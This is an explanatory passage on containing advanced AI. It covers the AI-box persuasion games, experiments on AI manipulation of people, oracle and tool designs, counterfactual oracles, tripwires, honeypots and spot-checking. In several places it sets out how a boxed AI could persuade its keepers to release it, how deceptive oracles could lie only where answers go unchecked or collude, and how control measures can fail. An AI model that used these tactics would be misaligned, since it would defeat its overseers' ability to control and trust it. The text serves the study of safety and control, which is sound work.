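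The obvious objection is that a keeper who has made up his mind can simply keep saying no.

### Yudkowsky's game

Yudkowsky heard this objection so often that in 2002 he offered to test it with a bet. One person plays a boxed AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays him a small sum.

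The gatekeeper may decide in advance never to give in. He can argue, ignore logic or drop out of character, as long as he keeps talking. The AI player may lie and use any kind of persuasion within the game, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The release must be voluntary, so the AI player doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words or by persuading him to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

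Other rules help the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players must assume that the cure works. The AI player also decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary machine. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and can't consult real friends.

Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after his first two games. Those games had rules only for the minimum time and the secrecy of the conversation, but he says he also followed what later became the AI player's rules. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. In a 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky explained that he didn't want people to read a transcript and say, "I wouldn't have been convinced by that."

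He won the first game against Nathan Russell in March 2002, for $10, and the second against David McFadzean that July, for $20. Other people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three of them after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He beat Carl Shulman, who later wrote about when a machine would choose cooperation over aggression. He lost to the next two gatekeepers, Russell Wallace and a player called D. Alex, then stopped playing because he disliked how losing affected him.

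### Other players

In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player known as Tuxedage reported a win in 2013 after an earlier loss. The "twice" is a little misleading, because in one of the two games Tuxedage was the gatekeeper and persuaded the AI player to concede. In the other, Tuxedage played the AI and got out, and a third person who read the log confirmed that the game had followed the rules. After thinking it over, the losing gatekeeper, SoundLogic, no longer stood by the decision to let the AI out, but described it as a phase that had lasted a while rather than a momentary lapse.

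To find out whether the win had been luck, Tuxedage then played two more games for money and lost both. One lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage's record as the AI was three wins and three losses.

A player called pinkgothic described another AI victory in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), and a confident gatekeeper reported losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Gatekeepers won the games in *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection* and *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, though the gatekeeper in the second game found it uninteresting.

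### What the games can prove

The AI player won eight of these sixteen games, but that fraction is weak evidence of how often people would release a real machine. The players chose to take part, and people are more likely to write up a surprising win than a dull refusal. Tuxedage thought that AI victories were rare among the many games people had played, and that gatekeepers should win by default.

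The secrecy makes the wins hard to interpret. A gatekeeper might have given in to help publicise the dangers of AI. The ban on real-world considerations was meant to prevent this, but nobody outside the game can check whether it did. Shulman thought collusion unlikely, because a player who had arranged his wins would probably not have then accepted two expensive games and lost them. Secrecy also keeps people who might one day guard a real machine from learning what to resist.

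The low stakes are a more serious weakness, since a gatekeeper who loses is out $10 and has endangered no one. Shulman said he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he was curious about the methods, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Yudkowsky's two later losses fit this, although two games can't establish it. But real gatekeepers would have more to gain as well as more to lose. In the game, real money gives the player a reason to refuse even when he thinks his character should agree, and an imaginary cure is less tempting than a real one.

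*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the results with real prisons, where guards seldom release prisoners voluntarily, even when the prisoners are cleverer. If Yudkowsky were in prison, he probably couldn't talk a guard into freeing him within a few hours. This is a good reason to doubt that the games resemble real guarding. But a prison guard doesn't expect the prisoner to cure diseases, and he rarely has the authority to free anyone. The gatekeeper in the game has the authority to open the box, and part of his job is to judge whether he should.

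The games do count against the much stronger claim that Yudkowsky was trying to refute, that no one determined to keep the machine in would ever let it out. If only one confident gatekeeper in a hundred could be persuaded, the chance that at least three of Yudkowsky's five would give in is about 1 in 100,000, assuming the games were honest and the gatekeepers typical. Even if the gatekeepers were not typical, some people who expected to hold out against a superintelligence gave in to a human typing at ordinary speed. Shulman accepted this and still favoured boxing where it makes sense.

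### Measuring machine persuasion

Researchers have since tested real AI systems as persuaders, with control groups and much larger samples. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

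In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it about 8 points, even though they had picked the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

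In the fourth experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. This decline matters a good deal for an election campaign but less for a box, because a keeper who regrets his decision a month later has already released the AI. SoundLogic's change of heart also came after the game.

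People can also be persuaded of things that aren't true. Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, told AI models to argue for conspiracy theories and, in three of four studies, let them invent evidence. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly failed to notice which persuaders were making things up. A keeper who relies on sensing when the machine is lying therefore has little protection.

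Two other experiments tested decisions instead of opinions. In one, a randomised trial reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025), 233 people made hypothetical choices about money and emotional conflicts. AI systems with a hidden aim swayed them significantly, and a system given only a manipulative goal could do as well as one equipped with established psychological techniques.

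Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested something closer to a release decision. Each of their 120 participants worked through four tasks with an AI that secretly aimed for a particular result in two of them. In one task, it posed as a coding assistant and tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. Across all four tasks, people without extra protection made the choice the AI was aiming for 65.4 per cent of the time. This figure includes any who would have made that choice anyway.

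None of these people was a trained guard who knew that the machine might be dangerous and that letting it out could be a catastrophe. Moving someone's view of a policy by 14 points, or getting a few more pence out of a £1 bonus, falls far short of persuading a guard to break the central rule of his job. So the studies give no estimate of how often a real guard would let an AI out. They do remove one reason for confidence, the idea that machines are clumsy persuaders, and the systems they tested were far less capable than a superintelligence.

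### Repairing the guard

A single gatekeeper with sole authority is a poor design, and nobody has to adopt it. Anders Sandberg, writing as Arenamontanus in Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, pointed out that a jail is a system that can check a guard's decisions and punish disloyalty, which makes it harder to persuade than any one member. The AI-box rules don't even let the gatekeeper sleep on a decision and ask other people about it.

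Whether a group of keepers is safer than one depends on how many of them must agree to open the box. Suppose the machine has a 50 per cent chance of persuading any one keeper, and three keepers decide independently. It gets out 12.5 per cent of the time if all three must agree, but 87.5 per cent of the time if any of them can open the box alone, which is worse than having a single keeper. Real keepers also talk to one another, and the machine may win over one who then persuades the rest, or convince each that a colleague is about to give in. Yudkowsky suggested several versions of the game with committees but didn't play them. Sandberg warned that badly organised groups can be very stupid, and that no one could prove even a good system secure against a superintelligence.

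The second guard could be another AI. Wachowiak and colleagues added a "warden" that read the conversation and privately warned the user when it detected manipulation. With the warden present, the manipulator achieved its hidden goal in only 30.4 per cent of attempts. The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator. It also sometimes warned users against honest help, which lowered the success rate of honest assistants by 8.6 percentage points. These results are encouraging for present systems, but almost a third of the manipulation attempts still worked, and a superintelligence might learn to write manipulative messages that the warden doesn't flag.

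Keepers could also restrict conversation, for instance by limiting the machine to very short answers. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this. When they limited the AI to about 50 words a message and a human typing speed, it did no better than the debaters, whom they had by then coached using the AI that beat them. Without those limits, the AI had relied heavily on volume, with replies that averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. But the limits only reduced it to the level of a very good human persuader, and the AI-box games suggest that human persuaders can sometimes convince a keeper to let them out.

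Yudkowsky proposed an even harsher game in which the gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any moment and has promised to do so at once, so the AI may have time for only one sentence. He had not played it but thought he would have a decent chance of winning as the AI. A gatekeeper who destroyed the AI before reading anything should be safe from persuasion, but he would also get nothing useful from it.

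The remaining option is to take away the gatekeeper's power to release the machine. Another user in the forum thread, Decivre, noted that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without holding the keys to their cells. If someone else holds the key, the machine can try to influence that person through the gatekeeper's reports. If nobody holds it, the keepers lose any benefits that depend on letting the machine act in the world, and Chalmers thought there might be many. Sandberg replied that a machine can in effect escape without anyone opening the box if people run a program it wrote on a connected computer, build something it designed or follow advice that looks innocent. He suggested passing its answers to someone other than the person who asks the questions. That second person still has to decide whether to act on them, and is likely to become less careful as more of the advice turns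 out to be good.

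## Machines limited by design: weak systems, oracles and tools

Designers could rely less on boxes and guards, which have to contain a machine that may be far cleverer than its keepers, by limiting the machine itself. They could make it weak, build it only to answer questions (an oracle), or build it to compute and display results without any goals of its own (a tool). Each limit makes the machine less useful, so anyone who drops the limit gains an advantage over those who keep it.

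### Stunting

Stunting means deliberately limiting a machine's speed, memory, knowledge or reasoning. Its makers can run it on slow processors, leave whole subjects out of its training, or stop each computation after a few seconds and take the best answer so far. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists similar limits for more recent kinds of AI, such as restricting its knowledge to one field, narrowing the actions open to it and letting it plan only a short way ahead.

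Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting a machine. If its makers limit it too little, it may still be clever enough to get round the limit, for instance by rewriting itself to run better on the same hardware, but if they limit it too much, it is just ordinary software. Stunting works only if some level of ability is both useful and safe, and the makers can find that level without overshooting.

For some jobs, a machine can be capable enough to be useful without being dangerous. A chess program beats every human player and threatens nobody, because it can only play chess. Keeping a machine both useful and safe gets harder as its job gets broader. A machine that plans vaccination campaigns needs information about what makes people trust a stranger's advice, and it could use that information to manipulate its operators.

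A limit on hardware may also stop working as software improves, because a better program may do on a slow processor what used to take a much faster one. A researcher named Berglas once proposed applying the limit worldwide by outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, though he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought this could work. The writer Gwern Branwen was more hopeful about controlling chips, because their production depends on a few expensive factories that governments could easily regulate.

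Time limits restrict only the thinking a machine does after it receives a question. A chess master can play a strong move in one second because of years of earlier study. Similarly, a machine with one second to answer could still give a manipulative answer if it had already learned in training how to influence people.

### Short-sighted machines

Designers could also make the machine give very little weight to future rewards, without limiting its abilities. A discount rate does this by making a reward count for less the later it arrives. If a reward loses half its value with every hour of delay, a reward due in 24 hours counts for 1/2²⁴ of the same reward now, or about one part in 17 million. Seizing a country would take longer than a day, so the machine should prefer to answer the question it has been given.

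But a machine can reach a distant result through steps that each bring a quick benefit. At noon it acquires some extra computing power because this will improve its answer by half past twelve. At one o'clock it still has that power, and a little more would help with the next answer. After a month it may control a great deal of hardware without ever having planned more than an hour ahead.

The discount also depends on how the machine measures time. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote a warning from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom about a machine that could "redefine millennia as seconds", which would turn a moral rule about the last instant of someone's life into permission to kill anyone. The same redefinition would undo a discount, since a plan that takes a century would then count as quick. Steep discounting makes a long-term plot less likely, but it also makes the machine more likely to be careless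 about later harm, because even with an accurate clock it has no reason to avoid harm that appears after its horizon. If its goals cover only the next hour, it has no reason not to recommend a chemical that poisons people tomorrow.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes machines by what they do with a request. If a government wants less malaria, an oracle tells it which measures would work. A genie carries out one command, such as draining a marsh, and then waits for the next. A sovereign receives an open-ended job, such as keeping the population healthy, and acts on its own judgment. A tool calculates the likely effect of each measure and displays the results without pursuing any goal.

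These differences can shrink in use. Officials who follow an oracle's instructions to the letter will drain the marsh just as a genie would. The oracle is safer only to the extent that they read the instructions first, understand them and are willing to refuse.

LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name "oracle" to Bostrom, although Good was already writing about "futuristic oracles" in 1962. In the fullest early study, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

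An oracle is dangerous partly because its goal is hard to specify. If it is told only to answer accurately, it could forecast that unemployment will be between 0 and 100 per cent, which is true but useless. If its makers reward precision, they have to decide how much precision is worth an extra risk of error. If they reward answers that satisfy the person asking, the machine may learn to flatter, since a false answer can satisfy as well as a true one. A rule to do nothing except answer is also hard to define, because every answer affects the person who reads it, and a rule against affecting anyone would forbid answers altogether. One of Bostrom's objections, summarised in Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that a machine's idea of "staying inside the box" could also change as it learns more about the world.

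Yudkowsky argued that every oracle will behave like an agent. For any question there are many wrong beliefs and few right ones, so a machine that reaches the right ones must have some process that selects them, and he regarded that process as having a goal. More computing power would serve that goal. In the extreme case described on LessWrong, the oracle kills everyone by turning all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to be surer of its answer.

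This argument is too quick, because a machine can select beliefs without seeking more matter. A pocket calculator selects one right answer out of endless wrong ones without trying to get a bigger chip. The conclusion follows only for a machine that also compares different ways of getting its answers, including ways that involve changing the world. A machine that people reward for its performance over thousands of questions might well do this, because changes it makes now would improve its later answers. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an oracle that accepts less accurate answers for a while if this helps it obtain more hardware and become more accurate later. If its goal is to answer as many questions as possible, it may nudge people towards asking easy ones.

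It could also make the world easier to predict. An oracle that forecasts the price of bread would have an easier job if the government fixed the price, so it has a reason to make price controls look attractive.

Some argue that an oracle is safe only if its goals fully match human goals. LessWrong concludes that anyone able to build such an oracle could build a safe free-acting machine instead. Defenders of oracles therefore look for ways to make them safe without a complete account of what people value. They can restrict the questions or change how the machine is rewarded for answering.

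### Safe questions

Yampolskiy proposed asking a superintelligence only "safe questions", which humans could eventually answer without it. For instance, a researcher with two possible cures for cancer might ask which to pursue first. In his view, the answer saves her time but doesn't really change the outcome, because she could have found the better treatment herself.

Saving time does change some things, such as which patients live and which company earns the money for its next project. But three other features make the researcher's question fairly safe. It is specific, so the machine can only name one of two treatments. It is checkable, because a trial will show whether the treatment works. And a bad choice is reversible, because she can stop the trial and turn to the other treatment. The question "How should we end poverty?" has none of these features. The machine would choose what to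 discuss and what to leave out, nobody could check the answer for decades, and by then the policy might have changed the country permanently.

People can check the answers to some questions that are far too hard for them to solve. A person may have no hope of finding the prime factors of an enormous number, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Answers about medicine and government are seldom this easy to check. People also can't always tell in advance whether an action is reversible. A company can withdraw a product, for example, but not the knowledge of how to make it.

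### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the machine's reason to manipulate anyone. They made the worst assumptions they could about its abilities and motives. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, some possible answer would get it released, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in that position will give the answer that frees it. Their counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. It works in five steps:

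1. The operators ask for a number that an automatic system will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle produces its answer, but nobody sees it yet.
3. A random event decides whether to hide the answer from people for good, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. This happens rarely, say one time in a hundred.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.
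5. If there is an erasure, no person ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the true figure, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for being close.

The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. It is rewarded only when the answer is erased before anyone reads it, and then a more accurate answer gets a higher reward. Because it can't tell in advance whether an answer will be erased, it gives its best answer every time.

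The reward has to favour honest estimates. If F is the true figure and o is the oracle's answer, one suitable reward is −(F − o)², which penalises large errors heavily. Averaged over the erased cases, the penalty is

E[(F − o)²] = Var(F) + (E[F] − o)².

Var(F) measures how unpredictable the figure is. The oracle can't reduce it, because nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't influence the figure. The oracle can only make the last term zero, by setting o equal to the average value F would have if the answer stayed hidden.

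Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When the prediction was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

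Making the counterfactual oracle safe means accepting that remaining error, which arises because the oracle takes no account of its own influence. An oracle rewarded for being right in public would have had a perfect record by moving the market. For the same company, it would have predicted 10.5, and the prediction would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

For warnings, people want an oracle to predict what would happen if nobody read its report. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good prediction of a danger should lead people to prevent it. If the oracle reports that a dam would fail if the report went unread, engineers can read it and repair the dam.

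The design works only if the automatic system cannot be manipulated, because that system does read the hidden answers. The oracle must also have no influence over the random event. With the squared penalty above, the oracle's reward is never more than zero, so it would do better if erasures never happened. A large bonus for each erased answer would instead give it a reason to cause erasures.

After an erasure, the operators have to go without an answer. They can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict that they would and base its answer on a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. The oracle will give useful answers about whether a new treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, so that the automatic system can score the answer. The oracle also learns only from erased cases, so at an erasure rate of one in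 a hundred, 500 lessons take about 50,000 questions. The 2021 design avoids losing real answers by having erasures happen only in the imagined world that the machine uses for planning, but the machine's answers are then only as good as that imagined world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest another oracle for questions whose true answers no automatic system could measure. It picks from a short list of harmless answers and is designed to maximise only the reward for its next answer. To find out which research project deserves money, the operators could fund the one it names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Because people read its answers, the oracle may still bring about what it predicts. Several such oracles working on parts of one question might also collude by giving answers that become harmful only when someone combines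 them.

All of this assumes that the machine tries to maximise the reward its designers wrote down. Bengio and colleagues describe a failure called goal misgeneralization, in which a machine learns a different goal that happened to produce the right behaviour during training. For instance, an oracle that had learned the goal of being believed would have a strong reason to manipulate its readers, whatever its formal reward.

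### The case for tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. He argued, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores many possible routes and shows the driver the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change a setting and get another. Nothing in the program depends on which road the driver takes, so it has no reason to trick the driver into taking a particular one.

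Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would score highest on some measure. An agent performs the action, while a tool summarises its calculation for a person, including the likely side effects and the alternatives. He thought that nearly all existing software kept calculation separate from action. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, could just as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with a score beside each. He expected general AI to work the same way by default, and thought such a tool might help so much with the theory of safe AI that it made earlier work on the subject pointless.

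*Tools versus agents* tests the distinction with a hypothetical machine that people ask to prevent human suffering. The machine finds two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases and makes people young and immortal. An agent carries out whichever plan scores higher, which could be the deadly one because the dead do not suffer. A person using a tool sees both plans and rejects the plan that kills everybody.

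That example is easy because the bad plan is obviously bad. Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky was really describing an oracle that makes plans, and that its best plan might be impossible for humans to understand. Someone would then have to make sure the machine produced only plans that people would approve of if they understood them, which is most of the problem tools were supposed to avoid. A driver can judge a route because he knows what he wants from it and the map shows nearly everything that matters. But a plan to rebuild a country's energy supply might have a million consequences, and a summary could list perhaps fifty of them.

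*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports a related point from Armstrong, that the summary may leave out the one drawback people would care about or describe the plan in its most attractive light. Karnofsky could answer that a tool without goals has no motive to mislead. That is a real advantage over a scheming agent, but an accidental omission can be as deadly as a deliberate one and just as hard for the reader to notice.

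Karnofsky's tool would also be very easy to turn into an agent. His two programs do the same calculation and differ only in the last instruction, which either reports the best action or performs it.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Branwen's essay gives two reasons to expect people to make that change. The first is economic. Users want to reach their destination, and advice about the route is only a means to that. A person who has to approve each step also limits how fast the whole process can run. If approving a trade takes as long as calculating it, even instant calculation only doubles the number of trades. Without the approval step, that limit disappears.

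His other reason is that agents should be better at thinking as well as acting. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it receives. He adds a short proof that the best agent can do anything the best tool can do, and sometimes more, because an agent can always decline to act and just report its conclusions.

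The proof concerns ability, and a user might still give up some ability for safety. The argument about learning also uses "action" for very different things. A program that decides which part of a photograph to examine closely is choosing, but its choice affects nothing outside the program and gives it no stake in what happens there. Branwen replies that there is no sharp boundary. Google Maps only displays routes, yet so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic it is predicting. He also thought that a very capable tool might need internal planning clever enough to discover dangerous instrumental goals. He considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

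Sotala and Yampolskiy expected owners to release their oracles for similar reasons. Trading programs were already acting within fractions of a second, and some missile-defence systems gave their operators only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. If one side in a market or a war removes the human decision, the other side is at a disadvantage if it keeps it. They add that even without competition, someone about to die may sensibly free a dangerous machine if he cares most about his own life and the machine offers any chance, however small, of saving him.

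People can also keep the formal power to decide while no longer really making the decision. One of their examples is APACHE, a computer program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust such a program, following its recommendations becomes normal practice and questioning them becomes difficult, until the program in effect decides the treatment. Officials have another reason to defer, since nobody can easily blame them for following the recommended procedure. Soldiers who shoot wherever a sniper-detecting robot points are close to taking orders from it, and giving the robot its own gun would remove only a formal human step.

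Some of this deference is reasonable. If a doctor overrules a program 20 times and is right only five times, her hospital has good grounds to tell her to stop. Branwen describes the same change in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From around 2007, mistakes introduced by the humans increasingly decided games. But a record of good advice shows only that the machine has been right about the questions people have asked so far. When an answer is subtly harmful, the people who might have caught it will have lost the habit and skill of checking.

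### The agents of 2026

The systems of 2026 largely bear out the economic prediction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes people. Its original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models were quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated chart adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. A system that completes a long task without a person approving each step is an agent in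 Karnofsky's sense. He was partly right about the route, since GPT-3 only continued whatever text people gave it. But companies went beyond such systems, and Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as focused on systems that plan and act on their own across almost every task people do.

The models' judgment has improved less than their coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America also reports. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, works best where a computer can check the results, as in coding and mathematics. This fits Branwen's claim that learning by acting makes systems more capable, though the benefit has so far been uneven.

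It also means that competitive pressure to remove humans is uneven. People choosing a research direction still gain by making the decision themselves, so keeping a human in charge is only a small disadvantage there. In programming, the human is more often the slow part. People can check much of the work in programming, but a test that confirms a program works doesn't reveal everything the agent did while writing it, so removing the human may be less safe than it looks. The Anthropic models that reached real computer systems in 2026 did so while trying to complete their assigned tests.

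### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors want to reverse the move towards agents. Their 2025 paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but has no goals of its own. Its world model produces theories that could account for the data, and a second component uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Both components estimate their own uncertainty, so when several theories fit the evidence, the system should report the disagreement instead of confidently picking one.

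The Scientist AI proposal revives both the oracle and the tool, and adds an account of how to keep the system from developing goals. Current language models learn first to imitate people, who sometimes deceive and generally want to survive, and then to please them. The Scientist AI would learn to explain what people say and do without copying it. Its training objective would not depend on its effects in the real world, so it could not score better by changing that world. As a further precaution, its operators could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This applies the idea behind the counterfactual oracle to forecasts that might otherwise fulfil themselves, such as the result of an election.

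Bengio and colleagues think such a system would become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that today's systems become more prone to deception as they grow. Their claim holds only if the designers choose an objective whose best solution is an honest account of the world. The paper sets out a research plan, not a finished system.

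Branwen argued earlier that agents learn better because they choose their own experiments. If so, a system that only explains should fall behind. Bengio and his co-authors answer that such a system can use its probabilities to work out which experiment would be most informative and leave people to carry it out. That preserves much of the benefit in science, where experiments are slow anyway, but less in trading or war. Honesty doesn't prevent misuse either, since an accurate explanation of how a disease spreads is useful to someone who wants to spread it. Bengio and his co-authors would have a second copy of the system withhold answers that break ethical guidelines.

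They also accept that people may build agents regardless, so they offer the Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if that probability is too high. The guardrail therefore needs some idea of what counts as harm, but they say in the same paper that it appears impossible to define right and wrong formally without listing every case. They propose that the guardrail also treat the meaning of an instruction as uncertain, so that an action that is harmful on some plausible reading gets a higher risk score, though an unusual but harmless action may get one too.

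Somebody still has to choose the guardrail's risk limit. If it allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day just under that limit has about a 97 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe within a year. An agent that acts often therefore needs a much stricter limit than one that acts rarely, but a stricter limit blocks more of the work its owner bought it to do.

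## Tripwires, traps and test questions

A tripwire is an automatic check that shuts the machine down when it detects a forbidden act or a danger sign. It needs only a definite line that the machine should never cross, whereas the Scientist AI's guardrail needs a general account of harm. After a shutdown, the machine's makers can study the recordings and decide whether to repair it, restart it or abandon the project.

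Bostrom's 2014 book sorted tripwires by what they monitor. A behavioural tripwire monitors what the machine does, for example with a detector beside the box that picks up any attempt to send a radio signal. An ability tripwire monitors how capable the machine is becoming. Its makers test it often in many subjects and pause it if it improves unexpectedly fast or comes close to a dangerous level. A content tripwire monitors the machine's internal workings and might stop it if the part that represents its goals changed.

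Bostrom hoped that content tripwires could catch a machine when it first decides to hide its intentions, while it is still vulnerable because it hasn't yet hidden anything. This works only if someone can read the machine's thoughts. Bostrom warned that neural networks might be too opaque for that and that this could be a reason to avoid them, but developers used them to build the leading systems of 2026.

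Tripwires based on an AI's abilities have become a policy idea. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discussed which abilities should trigger a commitment by AI developers to act. It paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of that ability that anyone could run in principle. For weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Most existing tests are much easier than that. It is reassuring when a model fails an easy test, but once models pass the easy tests, only a hard one can show whether they are dangerous. The paper left open who would enforce such commitments.

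An ability tripwire also needs a safety margin, because the machine keeps improving between tests. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 19 per cent between monthly tests and eightfold between yearly ones. Makers who test once a year would have to set the tripwire at an eighth of the dangerous level, where it might stop a lot of useful and harmless work.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) describes a machine whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its makers arrange things so that it can't reach that goal without first developing a dangerous ability, such as escaping from its sandbox. If it gained that ability, it would use it to switch itself off, and the shutdown would alert its makers. The weakness is that this gives the machine a reason to acquire the ability its makers fear, and they have to be sure that it can do no harm before it shuts down.

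A honeypot is something the machine is forbidden to use, left within reach to see whether it does. Bostrom suggested putting a fake network socket in the box of a machine that is supposed to have no interest in the internet. The socket leads to a shutdown switch, so it also works as a tripwire. A honeypot lets the machine's keepers test it immediately, while an ordinary tripwire might not be triggered for years.

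A test question is one whose answer the keepers already know. They mix test questions in with questions they want answered, and a wrong answer to a test question suggests that the machine is mistaken or lying. If the machine lies in one answer out of a hundred and can't recognise the test questions, 100 of them have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one lie, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance.

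### Checking answers at random

Keepers can also check some of the machine's real answers. Suppose an oracle has answered a million questions about chemistry, and each answer takes a chemist a day to check. The keepers choose 1,000 answers at random, and all of them are correct.

If the oracle's error rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At a higher error rate, the chance would be smaller. So the keepers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent. In general, if n random checks find no errors, the rate is probably below 3/n. Bostrom described this as a "bulk discount" on trustworthy answers, since the keepers learn something about a million answers from 1,000 days of work.

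But 0.3 per cent of a million is 3,000, so the oracle may still have given up to 3,000 wrong answers. That may be acceptable if the errors are ordinary slips, but a machine with a harmful goal could do damage with just one. If it hides one harmful answer among the million, the keepers' sample has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. To show by this method that the error rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million clean checks, which is more answers than they have. Random checking can therefore measure how often a machine errs, but it is unlikely to catch a rare, deliberate exception.

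The calculation also assumes that the machine treats checked and unchecked answers alike. The keepers can help ensure this by drawing the sample only after the machine has submitted all its answers. But the machine may still know which answers people can check. Suppose a laboratory can test 900,000 of the answers within a week, while the other 100,000 concern the effects of chemicals over 50 years. The sample can only come from the first group. As Bostrom pointed out, a deceptive oracle could answer the first group correctly and lie in the second, and the sample would not reveal the lies.

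A clean record also covers only the answers the machine has already given. It is evidence about future answers only if the machine and its situation stay much the same, and makers who keep improving the machine change both.

### Asking several oracles

When nobody can check an oracle's answer, the keepers could ask several oracles the same question and compare their answers. In Bostrom's version, the oracles have slightly different programs and information and can't communicate with each other. A simple mechanism shows people an answer only if all the oracles agree on it.

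The idea depends on what game theorists call a Schelling point, a choice that people who can't communicate each make because they expect the others to make it too. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. Bostrom thought the truth could be a Schelling point for oracles. Oracles that want to give matching answers but can't agree on a lie may do best to be honest, because there are many possible lies but only one truth.

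Comparing two oracles' answers catches lies more reliably when a question has many possible false answers. If the keepers ask for a number between 1 and 1,000, two oracles that each pick a false answer at random will match about once in a thousand times. But a yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so two lying oracles will always match. So if keepers restrict a machine to very short answers to limit what it can say to them, they also make its lies harder to catch by comparison.

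Oracles can also agree for reasons other than honesty. Oracles that learned from the same books will make the same mistakes. If they want similar things, they may settle on the same lie without communicating. For example, if asked whether a proposed machine is safe to build, each oracle might reason that "yes" would lead to another machine with goals like its own, and that the others would reason the same way.

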